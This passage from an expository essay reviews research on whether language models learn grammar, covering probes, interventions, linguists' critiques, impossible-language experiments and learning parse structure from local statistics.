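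The larger distance in the infinitival sentence could be due to the word "to", which comes between the pair. But "to" can't explain why the distance is smaller in the finite sentence than in the bare one, since the pair is adjacent in both. To keep the main verb the same, the researchers also compared "expect he ate" with "expect him to eat", and found the same order in every model.

Chen and Chin base their explanation on Chomsky's theory that grammar builds sentences in chunks called phases. A finite clause is a phase, and they suggest, as one possible account, that words inside a completed phase get more similar vectors. The theory describes which grammatical operations can affect elements inside a phase and makes no prediction about vectors, so the link between phases and vectors is an added assumption.

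The finite pair, "he" and "ate", might also be close because the two words agree in form. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the vector for a verb like "expect" with the vector for a verb like "think", without changing the words of the sentence. If the verb's vector carries information about the kind of clause that follows, "him" and "eat" should move closer together, and "what" and "him" should move apart. Replacing "think" with "expect" should do the reverse.

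All four changes went as predicted in 8 of the 13 models. Swapping two verbs that take the same kind of clause had smaller effects with no consistent direction. The five failures were not all alike:

- In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between "what" and the lower subject moved the wrong way in both directions of the swap.
- In Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, the lower subject and verb did not come closer when the researchers inserted a verb like "think". In Qwen3-4B they moved apart.

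Chen and Chin have no explanation for why these particular models differ, and size doesn't predict it.

The patching rules out branching bias and cues from function words in the sentence as explanations, because the words and their order stay the same while the distances change. But the information comes from a verb, and the model can use that verb to predict what kind of clause will follow. The verb is a lexical cue in a broad sense, and it affects how the model represents the words after it.

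The study measures the distance computed by the probe, not the next word the model predicts. It shows that information about clauses affects later representations, but the researchers leave open whether the model's behaviour depends on that information. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Agarwal, Jian, Manning and Murty compared 32 models in 2025 and, as Chen and Chin report, found that the accuracy of structural probes did not predict scores on minimal pairs.

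### Structure that doesn't reach the output

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, measured models' internal information and their output on the same sentences. They studied who does the action in the lower clause, which is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" and John in "John promised Mary to leave". Picking the nearest noun gives the right answer for "told" but the wrong one for "promised".

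Their test, published in September 2026, has 48 items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half of each type. For every item they asked the same two-way question in three ways:

1. **Output:** which answer does the model give a higher probability after a question or a choice of paraphrases?
2. **Readout:** which name scores higher if the model's own final step, which turns vectors into word probabilities, is applied to an earlier layer?
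3. **Probe:** which name does a simple trained classifier choose from the internal vectors?

The readout and probe figures in the table are for the best layer. "Instruct" models had further training in following instructions.

| Model | Output | Readout | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59.4% | 70.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |
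| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9% | 58.3% | 66.7% |

The gap was widest for "promised" sentences. On one version of the test, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered 25% of them correctly, while the probe was right for 90.3%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the understood subject but default to the nearest noun when they answer.

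Part of the gap comes from the method. With 48 two-way items, the accuracy of guessing typically varies by about 7 percentage points either side of 50%, and the best score across dozens of layers and several sets of vectors can easily pass 60% by chance. The probe scores for the two Gemma models and Llama-3.2-1B Instruct are therefore weak evidence that anything is encoded.

The probe could also learn that "promised" goes with the first name and "told" with the second. To check this, the researchers trained the probe without any items containing a given verb, then tested it on that verb. For "promised" sentences, accuracy in the six smaller models dropped by at least 30 points. Only Qwen3-14B Instruct passed, with accuracy falling from 95.8% to 94.4% using the study's default set of vectors. So the largest gap in the study, 25% against 90.3%, comes from a model whose probe depended on recognising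 particular verbs.

Qwen3-14B Instruct gives the strongest evidence of encoded structure, but its gap depends on how the question is asked. In the paraphrase test, it got 58.3% of the "promised" sentences right. It got 93.8% and 95.8% in two formats where the researchers averaged over both orders of the answer options, and 50% in another format without this averaging. So this model often expresses the understood subject, and a preference for one answer position may account for much of its apparent failure.

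Interventions give more direct evidence that a model may not use structure that a probe can read. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the researchers pushed the vectors along the direction the probe had found, at up to five times a standard strength. None of the 32 answers they tracked changed to the other option, so these answers did not depend on that direction, even though the probe could read the information there.

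Patching had some effect. The researchers replaced the vectors for both names and the lower verb with those from another sentence. They then measured how many more wrong answers became right when the other sentence had the matching answer than when it did not. In the two patched models without instruction training, this worked best within about two layers of the layer where the probe did best. In the two instruction-trained models, it worked best ten layers later. The largest gain was 37 percentage points, for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct.

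The test concerns understood subjects, not phrase boundaries, so it is only indirect evidence about constituents. Sentences with "told" and "promised" have the same word order, so a fixed branching preference couldn't explain the probe's correct answers for both. Lexical cues could still explain them, because the verb determines the answer.

### Editing a word's role

Other interventions change the output itself. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reviews several on questions like "What did she see?", where "what" is linked to a gap later in the sentence. The most effective method in a 2024 comparison, Distributed Alignment Search, learns a direction in the model's vectors that switches its prediction from one continuation to another. Like a probe, it learns from examples, so it could find a direction that works for the task but the model doesn't normally rely on. The review also describes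 a "lexical boost", in which interventions had stronger effects when the two sentences' subjects were both animate or both inanimate. If the models stored the structure separately from the words, animacy should make no difference.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from a formula for what the vectors should contain. If a sentence's vector were just the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same one. Their formula pairs each word with a role:

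*E* = *W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*

*fᵢ* is the vector for a word, *rᵢ* is the vector for its role, such as "subject", and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. The same words in different roles therefore give a different sum. *W* and *b* convert the result to the size and scale of the model's vectors. Training sets all these values so that *E* matches the model's vectors as closely as possible.

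The choice of roles makes this a test of syntax. McCoy and colleagues studied seven language models, using the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, from which another network can often reconstruct the whole sentence. Roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, matched these vectors much better than roles based on the word's place in the dependency tree. They conclude that the vectors mainly encode word order. A search for trees in these vectors alone would therefore find little.

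They then studied GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, while it rewrote sentences. One task was to turn statements into questions. To turn "The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician" into a question, the model has to move "would", even though "will" comes first. After seeing an example, GPT-OSS got over 96% right. The small GPT-2 models described earlier could barely form questions, but GPT-OSS is far larger and was trained on far more text, so its success is weak evidence about what children could learn from the speech they hear.

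The researchers could change the model's behaviour by changing the role attached to a word. When they changed the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" from the subject's adjective to the object's, the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

This is better evidence that the model uses what it encodes than a probe's accuracy, because the output changes to match the edited role. Neither a branching preference nor the words themselves can explain the change, since both are the same before and after the edit. But the edit changes roles the model has already assigned, so it doesn't show how the model assigned them. In these sentences, an adjective modifies the next noun, so a model could get the role of "clever" right from word order and parts of speech, without building a tree.

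## Whether learning from cues counts as learning grammar

If GPT-OSS decides what "clever" modifies by attaching each adjective to the next noun, it is using a cue rather than a tree. Premise 4, that matching gold trees requires knowledge of grammar, therefore depends on whether a model that works this way knows any grammar. Some researchers treat cues as a substitute for grammar, while others treat them as the evidence from which any learner, child or machine, has to work out grammar.

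### Cues as a substitute

A cue can give the right answer on most sentences without being the rule that speakers follow. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, by Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir, illustrates this with the task GPT-OSS did well on, turning statements into questions. A learner that always moved the first auxiliary to the front would turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into "Is the boy who singing can dance?" But it would form the right question from "The boy can dance", so simple sentences don't show whether a learner has adopted this rule.

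The first-auxiliary rule uses only word order, not hierarchy, and fails on less common sentences. Parsing scores on ordinary text can hide such a rule, just as they hide the determiner rule's mistakes about where "with a broom" attaches.

A rule can be local and still belong to grammar. English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word, and any full description of English includes that rule. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, a thesis from the early 2000s, uses this example and argues that a learner can work out from the data which patterns are better described by rules about structure and which by rules about word order. It accepts that children may have an innate capacity for hierarchical rules but denies that the capacity is specific to language. Learning a cue is therefore an alternative to learning grammar only when the cue stands in for a pattern that depends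 on structure, such as question formation.

### Cues as evidence

Function words are part of grammar. Knowing that "the" begins a noun phrase comes close to knowing the rule "noun phrase → determiner noun". A parser that has learned this from text has learned at least one rule of English.

Constituents also leave traces in word sequences, and algorithms have exploited these traces for 70 years or more, according to the linguist Mark Liberman in Language Log's *Latent trees* (2025). In his example, a program divides a three-word phrase by counting how often each neighbouring pair occurs in about a billion words of medical text and grouping the more frequent pair.

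| Phrase | Count of first pair | Count of second pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sickle cell anemia | 10,561 | 2,422 | (sickle cell) anemia |
| rat bile duct | 203 | 22,366 | rat (bile duct) |
| small intestinal activity | 8,723 | 120 | (small intestinal) activity |
| inadequate topical cooling | 4 | 195 | inadequate (topical cooling) |

The first two phrases are both three nouns in a row, so part-of-speech tags could not distinguish them. The counts can be used to distinguish them because the people who wrote the text used "sickle cell" and "bile duct" as units.

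The idea goes back at least to the linguist Zellig Harris, who in 1955 proposed finding the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words by measuring how predictable each element is from the one before it. *Bootstrapping Structure into Language*, another thesis from the early 2000s, describes a system that finds the trees of sentences by aligning them with each other, without knowing the grammar beforehand.

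Word-pair counts alone are of little use for parsing whole sentences, since trees built from word associations in captions were nearly random. Jerry Packard, a reader of Liberman's post, accepted that statistics can find constituents but thought they fell short on phenomena such as agreement and what pronouns refer to. Liberman replied that statistical approaches to those exist too. The compound PCFG fits Packard's distinction, since it bracketed English well but judged agreement at chance. The transformers that do well on agreement do not fit it.

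### A parser that fails on unusual sentences

A model might use cues to parse ordinary English well but fail on reordered or nonsense sentences. How much that failure matters depends on how an English speaker would handle the same sentences.

Reversed text is a poor test of whether a model has learned grammar, because English grammar does not cover "cat a chased dog the", and a speaker meeting it for the first time would probably struggle too. Nonsense words make a better test, because a speaker can tell at once that "the florp" is the subject of "the florp glinned a drabe". A model that cannot may have learned how particular words behave without learning rules for categories such as noun and verb.

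Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that a statistical model would treat the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ to a similar sentence, "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", and 2⁻⁹³ to its reversal, which makes the grammatical order about eight times as probable. One pair is weak evidence, but these probabilities reflect a distinction that Chomsky expected such models to miss.

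Failures on complicated sentences are harder to interpret. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews tests of agreement in nested clauses. Versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa were almost always right on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are for his car". Adding "near the cabinet" between "the man" and "holds" reduced their accuracy to below chance, while people generally do better. The models seemed to use a cue that worked only when the subject and verb were adjacent.

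Andrew Lampinen then tested two models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, after showing them two example sentences. The smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost all the structures. The examples made the comparison fairer, because the people in earlier experiments had received instructions. Lampinen's models were also much larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not account for the whole improvement. Still, both models improved further when he gave them eight examples, so a test without examples can underestimate a network's ability.

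People also fail on some grammatical sentences, such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". Linguists attribute these failures to limited working memory rather than to the speaker's grammar. Ziv and colleagues argue that this distinction between what a speaker knows and what a speaker manages to do doesn't apply to current models, because there is no reason to think more time or memory would change a model's answers. Lampinen's results count somewhat against this, since the examples changed the answers without changing the network's parameters. But examples supply information about the task, which extra time does not.

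A cleaner test controls the training text so that a cue and a structural rule fit it equally well. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes one by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which subjects and verbs were always adjacent. The text contained no sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", so "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" both fitted it. In such sentences, the models still preferred "is" to "are", as the subject rule requires.

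How a network is trained affects which rule it learns. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective and obtained the hierarchical rule. Each network therefore has to be tested to see whether it learned a cue or a structural rule. A parser that passes only on ordinary sentences is a counterexample to premise 4, unless partial knowledge of grammar is enough to satisfy the premise.

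### The case for grammar in language models

Futrell and Mahowald think partial knowledge is enough to be interesting. They argue that language models have learned a meaningful part of what linguists study and are "not purely relying on heuristics or memorization or cheap tricks", though they don't think the models replace linguistic theory. Their evidence comes mainly from agreement tests, controlled training like that of Ahuja and colleagues, and interventions on models' internal states. They acknowledge that some models are right for the wrong reasons.

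The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with critical commentaries. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, trace many of the objections to one argument, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman":

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like older models that counted word sequences, are statistical models trained on strings of words.
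3. Linguists have known since 1957 that the statistics of strings cannot characterise such a system.
4. Therefore language models do not model language.

They deny that 4 follows from 2 and 3. Chomsky's criticism applied to models that could represent only short sequences, whereas a modern network may represent something its training text does not spell out. They point out that people learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only sound patterns. Probabilistic grammars also show that a model can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. The neural PCFGs are grammars of this kind, and they learn from strings, although their designers supplied the hierarchy.

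Futrell and Mahowald concede that models' "latent parses can be wrong" and that models do not always generalise as people do. They reject the conclusion that a model has no linguistic structure just because it does not parse every sentence as a human would. Such a failure would instead show that the model's knowledge is incomplete or different.

They also describe grammar as a "real pattern", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a description that explains a system's behaviour even if no single part of the system corresponds to it. For instance, people believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never had that thought. If knowing grammar required a circuit that implemented a rule exactly, they argue, neither brains nor networks would know grammar.

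This definition may be too broad, because a grammar might describe the behaviour of the determiner rule quite well on simple sentences. In a commentary on the target article, the philosopher Raphaël Millière proposes the stricter standard that a candidate algorithm must predict a model's behaviour under new interventions and on inputs unlike the training data. The parser in the hard case would fail that test.

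### The critics' case

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call language models "useless for linguistics". In their view, human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought. These structures determine meaning, whether or not people put them into words. Language models analyse only the words, which Bolhuis and colleagues regard as a flattened product of the system. They add that children build syntactic structures even without relevant input and pass through stages that match neither adult speech nor the way models learn.

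Much of this would still hold if a model produced perfect trees, because a tree over words does not show that the model's structures determine meaning, or that it learned as a child does. But Futrell and Mahowald are right that the argument does not rule out learning hierarchical structure from strings, since a model trained on flat data need not learn flat structure.

Elliot Murphy and colleagues rely more on test results. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, they tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025. It succeeded on some tests that they say depend on surface statistics but failed to generalise basic phrase structure rules. One prompt defined "glart" as both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald replied that, as professional linguists,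 they were unsure of the answer themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended and noted how the answer might change if "glart" did not work like English "please".

One prompt does not overturn the other results, but the exchange raises a doubt about asking models whether sentences are grammatical. Such questions test whether a model can analyse language, which many fluent speakers do badly. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that a model may use a different system to answer them than to produce ordinary text.

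*Machine yearning*, a 2026 commentary by Murphy, Morosi, Leivada and Nevins, objects that evidence about dependency links does not establish constituents. This is a fair criticism of structural probes, which reveal little about verb phrases. The commentary also argues that neural networks can approximate almost any pattern, so fluent output reveals little about the underlying system. That argument carries less weight for parsing scores, because a network's ability to fit any text gives no reason to expect it to match trees it was never shown, unless researchers used gold trees to tune it.

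### Models as stand-ins for other learners

Ziv and colleagues ask separately whether a language model is a good theory of human language and whether its success supports some other theory, two questions that the dispute tends to merge. They answer no to the first, partly because models assign probabilities and have no separate notion of correctness. People can tell that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong even though it is a likely error, and that some very unlikely sentences are correct.

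For the second question, they set out what they call the Proxy View. A researcher might believe that children learn language with few biases specific to language. That theory is difficult to test directly, but a language model also lacks strong linguistic biases. If the model learned a pattern from a realistic amount of text, children might be able to as well, even if the model's grasp of the pattern was flawed.

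They tried this on eight models. The smallest had trained on 8.6 million tokens, roughly ten months of a child's input, and the largest, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 9 trillion, more than 800,000 years of input. One test used the question "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" Because "which boy" is the object of both verbs, putting "Ann" after "loved" would be ungrammatical. A model passed if it gave "yesterday" a higher probability than "Ann" after "loved".

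Another test compared the grammatical question "Who did you say that Sue loves?" with the ungrammatical "Who did you say that loves Sue?" Children have almost no direct evidence for the difference. Among 11,308 utterances addressed to children, there were two questions of the first kind and none of the second. On both tests, every model except Llama preferred the ungrammatical version in the large majority of cases.

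Ziv and colleagues conclude that the models currently give no support to a theory without strong linguistic biases. The tests are lenient in that any preference for the right word counts as success. But each compares two different words, such as "loves" and "Sue", so the result may partly reflect how common the words are. The researchers also note that recent versions of ChatGPT seem to handle the second pattern, perhaps because their training text is vast or includes linguistics papers about it.

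Likewise, even if an unsupervised parser has no grammar in any strong sense, its score could still show that ordinary text contains enough information to locate many constituents. But the highest-scoring parsers are poor models of an unbiased learner, because a PCFG assumes from the start that sentences have trees.

### Learning to parse from local statistics

In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) showed how a learner can get from local cues to a grammar. They generated artificial languages with *L* levels and *v* symbols at each level. Each rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols of the level below, and the symbols at the bottom are the words. With two levels, a sentence has four to nine words. A five-word sentence may divide after its second word or its third, so no fixed tree works for every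 sentence.

The network receives a sentence and has to name the single symbol at the top of its tree. The researchers propose that it could learn to do this as follows:

1. Measure how the presence of each pair of neighbouring words correlates with the top symbol.
2. Group the pairs that have the same pattern of correlations, because they come from the same hidden symbol.
3. Do the same for strings of three words, after subtracting the correlations that come from the pairs inside them.
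4. Mark where each hidden symbol could occur, and repeat the procedure one level up with these symbols in place of words.

Parley and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the rules when the number of symbols is very large. They also predicted how many training sentences a deep network would need:

*P*\* ≃ (*p*₂²/2)^(1−*L*) · *v* · *m*₃ · *m*₂^(*L*−1)

Here *p*₂ is the probability that a symbol splits in two, and *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the numbers of two-way and three-way rules for each symbol. In the least ambiguous languages the researchers tested, the number of sentences needed grows as *v*², so doubling the number of symbols quadruples it. In more ambiguous three-level languages it grows as *v*⁵, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies it by 32. Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs layer by layer, matched both predictions. Transformers matched the first,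 and the researchers don't report testing them on the second.

Each step uses a local cue, but together the steps produce a parser. An English version might notice that "the dog" and "the garden" occur in similar contexts and treat both as one kind of unit. It could then learn that two such units joined by "in" behave like a single one, and so bracket "the dog in the garden". The determiner rule cannot do this, however local the evidence each method uses, because it applies its cue only to words, while this learner also applies its cues to the groups it has already found.

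The result covers a narrow class of languages. In these languages, every word is at the same depth, and no symbol can contain another of its own kind, as an English clause can contain another clause. The network also learns from the top symbol of each sentence, which a language model is not given. Parley and colleagues expect next-word prediction to produce similar learning but have not shown that it does. The claim that networks follow their procedure is a conjecture, and the matching data requirements support it only indirectly.

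In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer without labels to fill in blanks in an artificial language with two three-word patterns, BAA and ABA. Each letter stands for a class of words. M words appeared only with BAA, and N words only with ABA. Both patterns contain two A's and one B, so counting the A's and B's near a word cannot distinguish M from N.

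The network had separated A words from B words after 4,000 training steps and M words from N words after 39,200. In a control language where M and N both accompanied ABA, a network trained 15 times as long never separated M from N. The researchers conclude that a learned structure becomes a unit for further learning. But their patterns are fixed strings of three neighbouring words, so a model could succeed by tracking the order of word classes, without any hierarchy.

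### Disagreements about facts and about the word "grammar"

Researchers disagree about whether language models learn "impossible" languages, which break the patterns of human ones, as easily as real languages. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, say that they often do, and that the impossible languages that are harder for models are simply more complex or random. Futrell and Mahowald answer that *Mission: Impossible Language Models* found every altered version of English harder to learn than English. Ziv and colleagues extended that experiment to Italian, Russian and Hebrew, and found that the altered version was sometimes easier. Testing more languages with agreed measures of difficulty could settle the question.

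The reversed-text results that Bolhuis and colleagues cite have little bearing on trees, however. Bolhuis and colleagues define impossible languages as those whose rules depend on linear order instead of constituents. Reversed English keeps every constituent intact, so a learner sensitive only to hierarchy should learn it as easily as English. It is also unclear whether people can learn only possible languages. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants in one experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment because brain activity differed between the two languages, which is compatible with participants learning both equally well.

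Whether a model handles nested agreement, nonsense words or rare question types is also a factual question, and the answer depends on the model, the training text and how researchers test it. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results, because the participants mean different things by "grammar".

| What "grammar" means | Whether a high parsing score on ordinary text is enough to show it |
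|---|---|
| Regularities in how words form phrases | Yes, if branching bias and tuning do not explain the score |
| Rules that extend to new words and unusual structures | No, because cues can fit ordinary text |
| A standard of correctness separate from probability, as Ziv and colleagues require | No, because a parser can bracket sentences without judging them |
| A mental system whose structures determine meaning, as Bolhuis and colleagues require | No, whatever the score |

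Premise 4 is nearly true by definition in the first sense and false in the other three. Someone who defends the premise using the first sense, which is the weakest, cannot conclude that a model knows grammar in any of the others.
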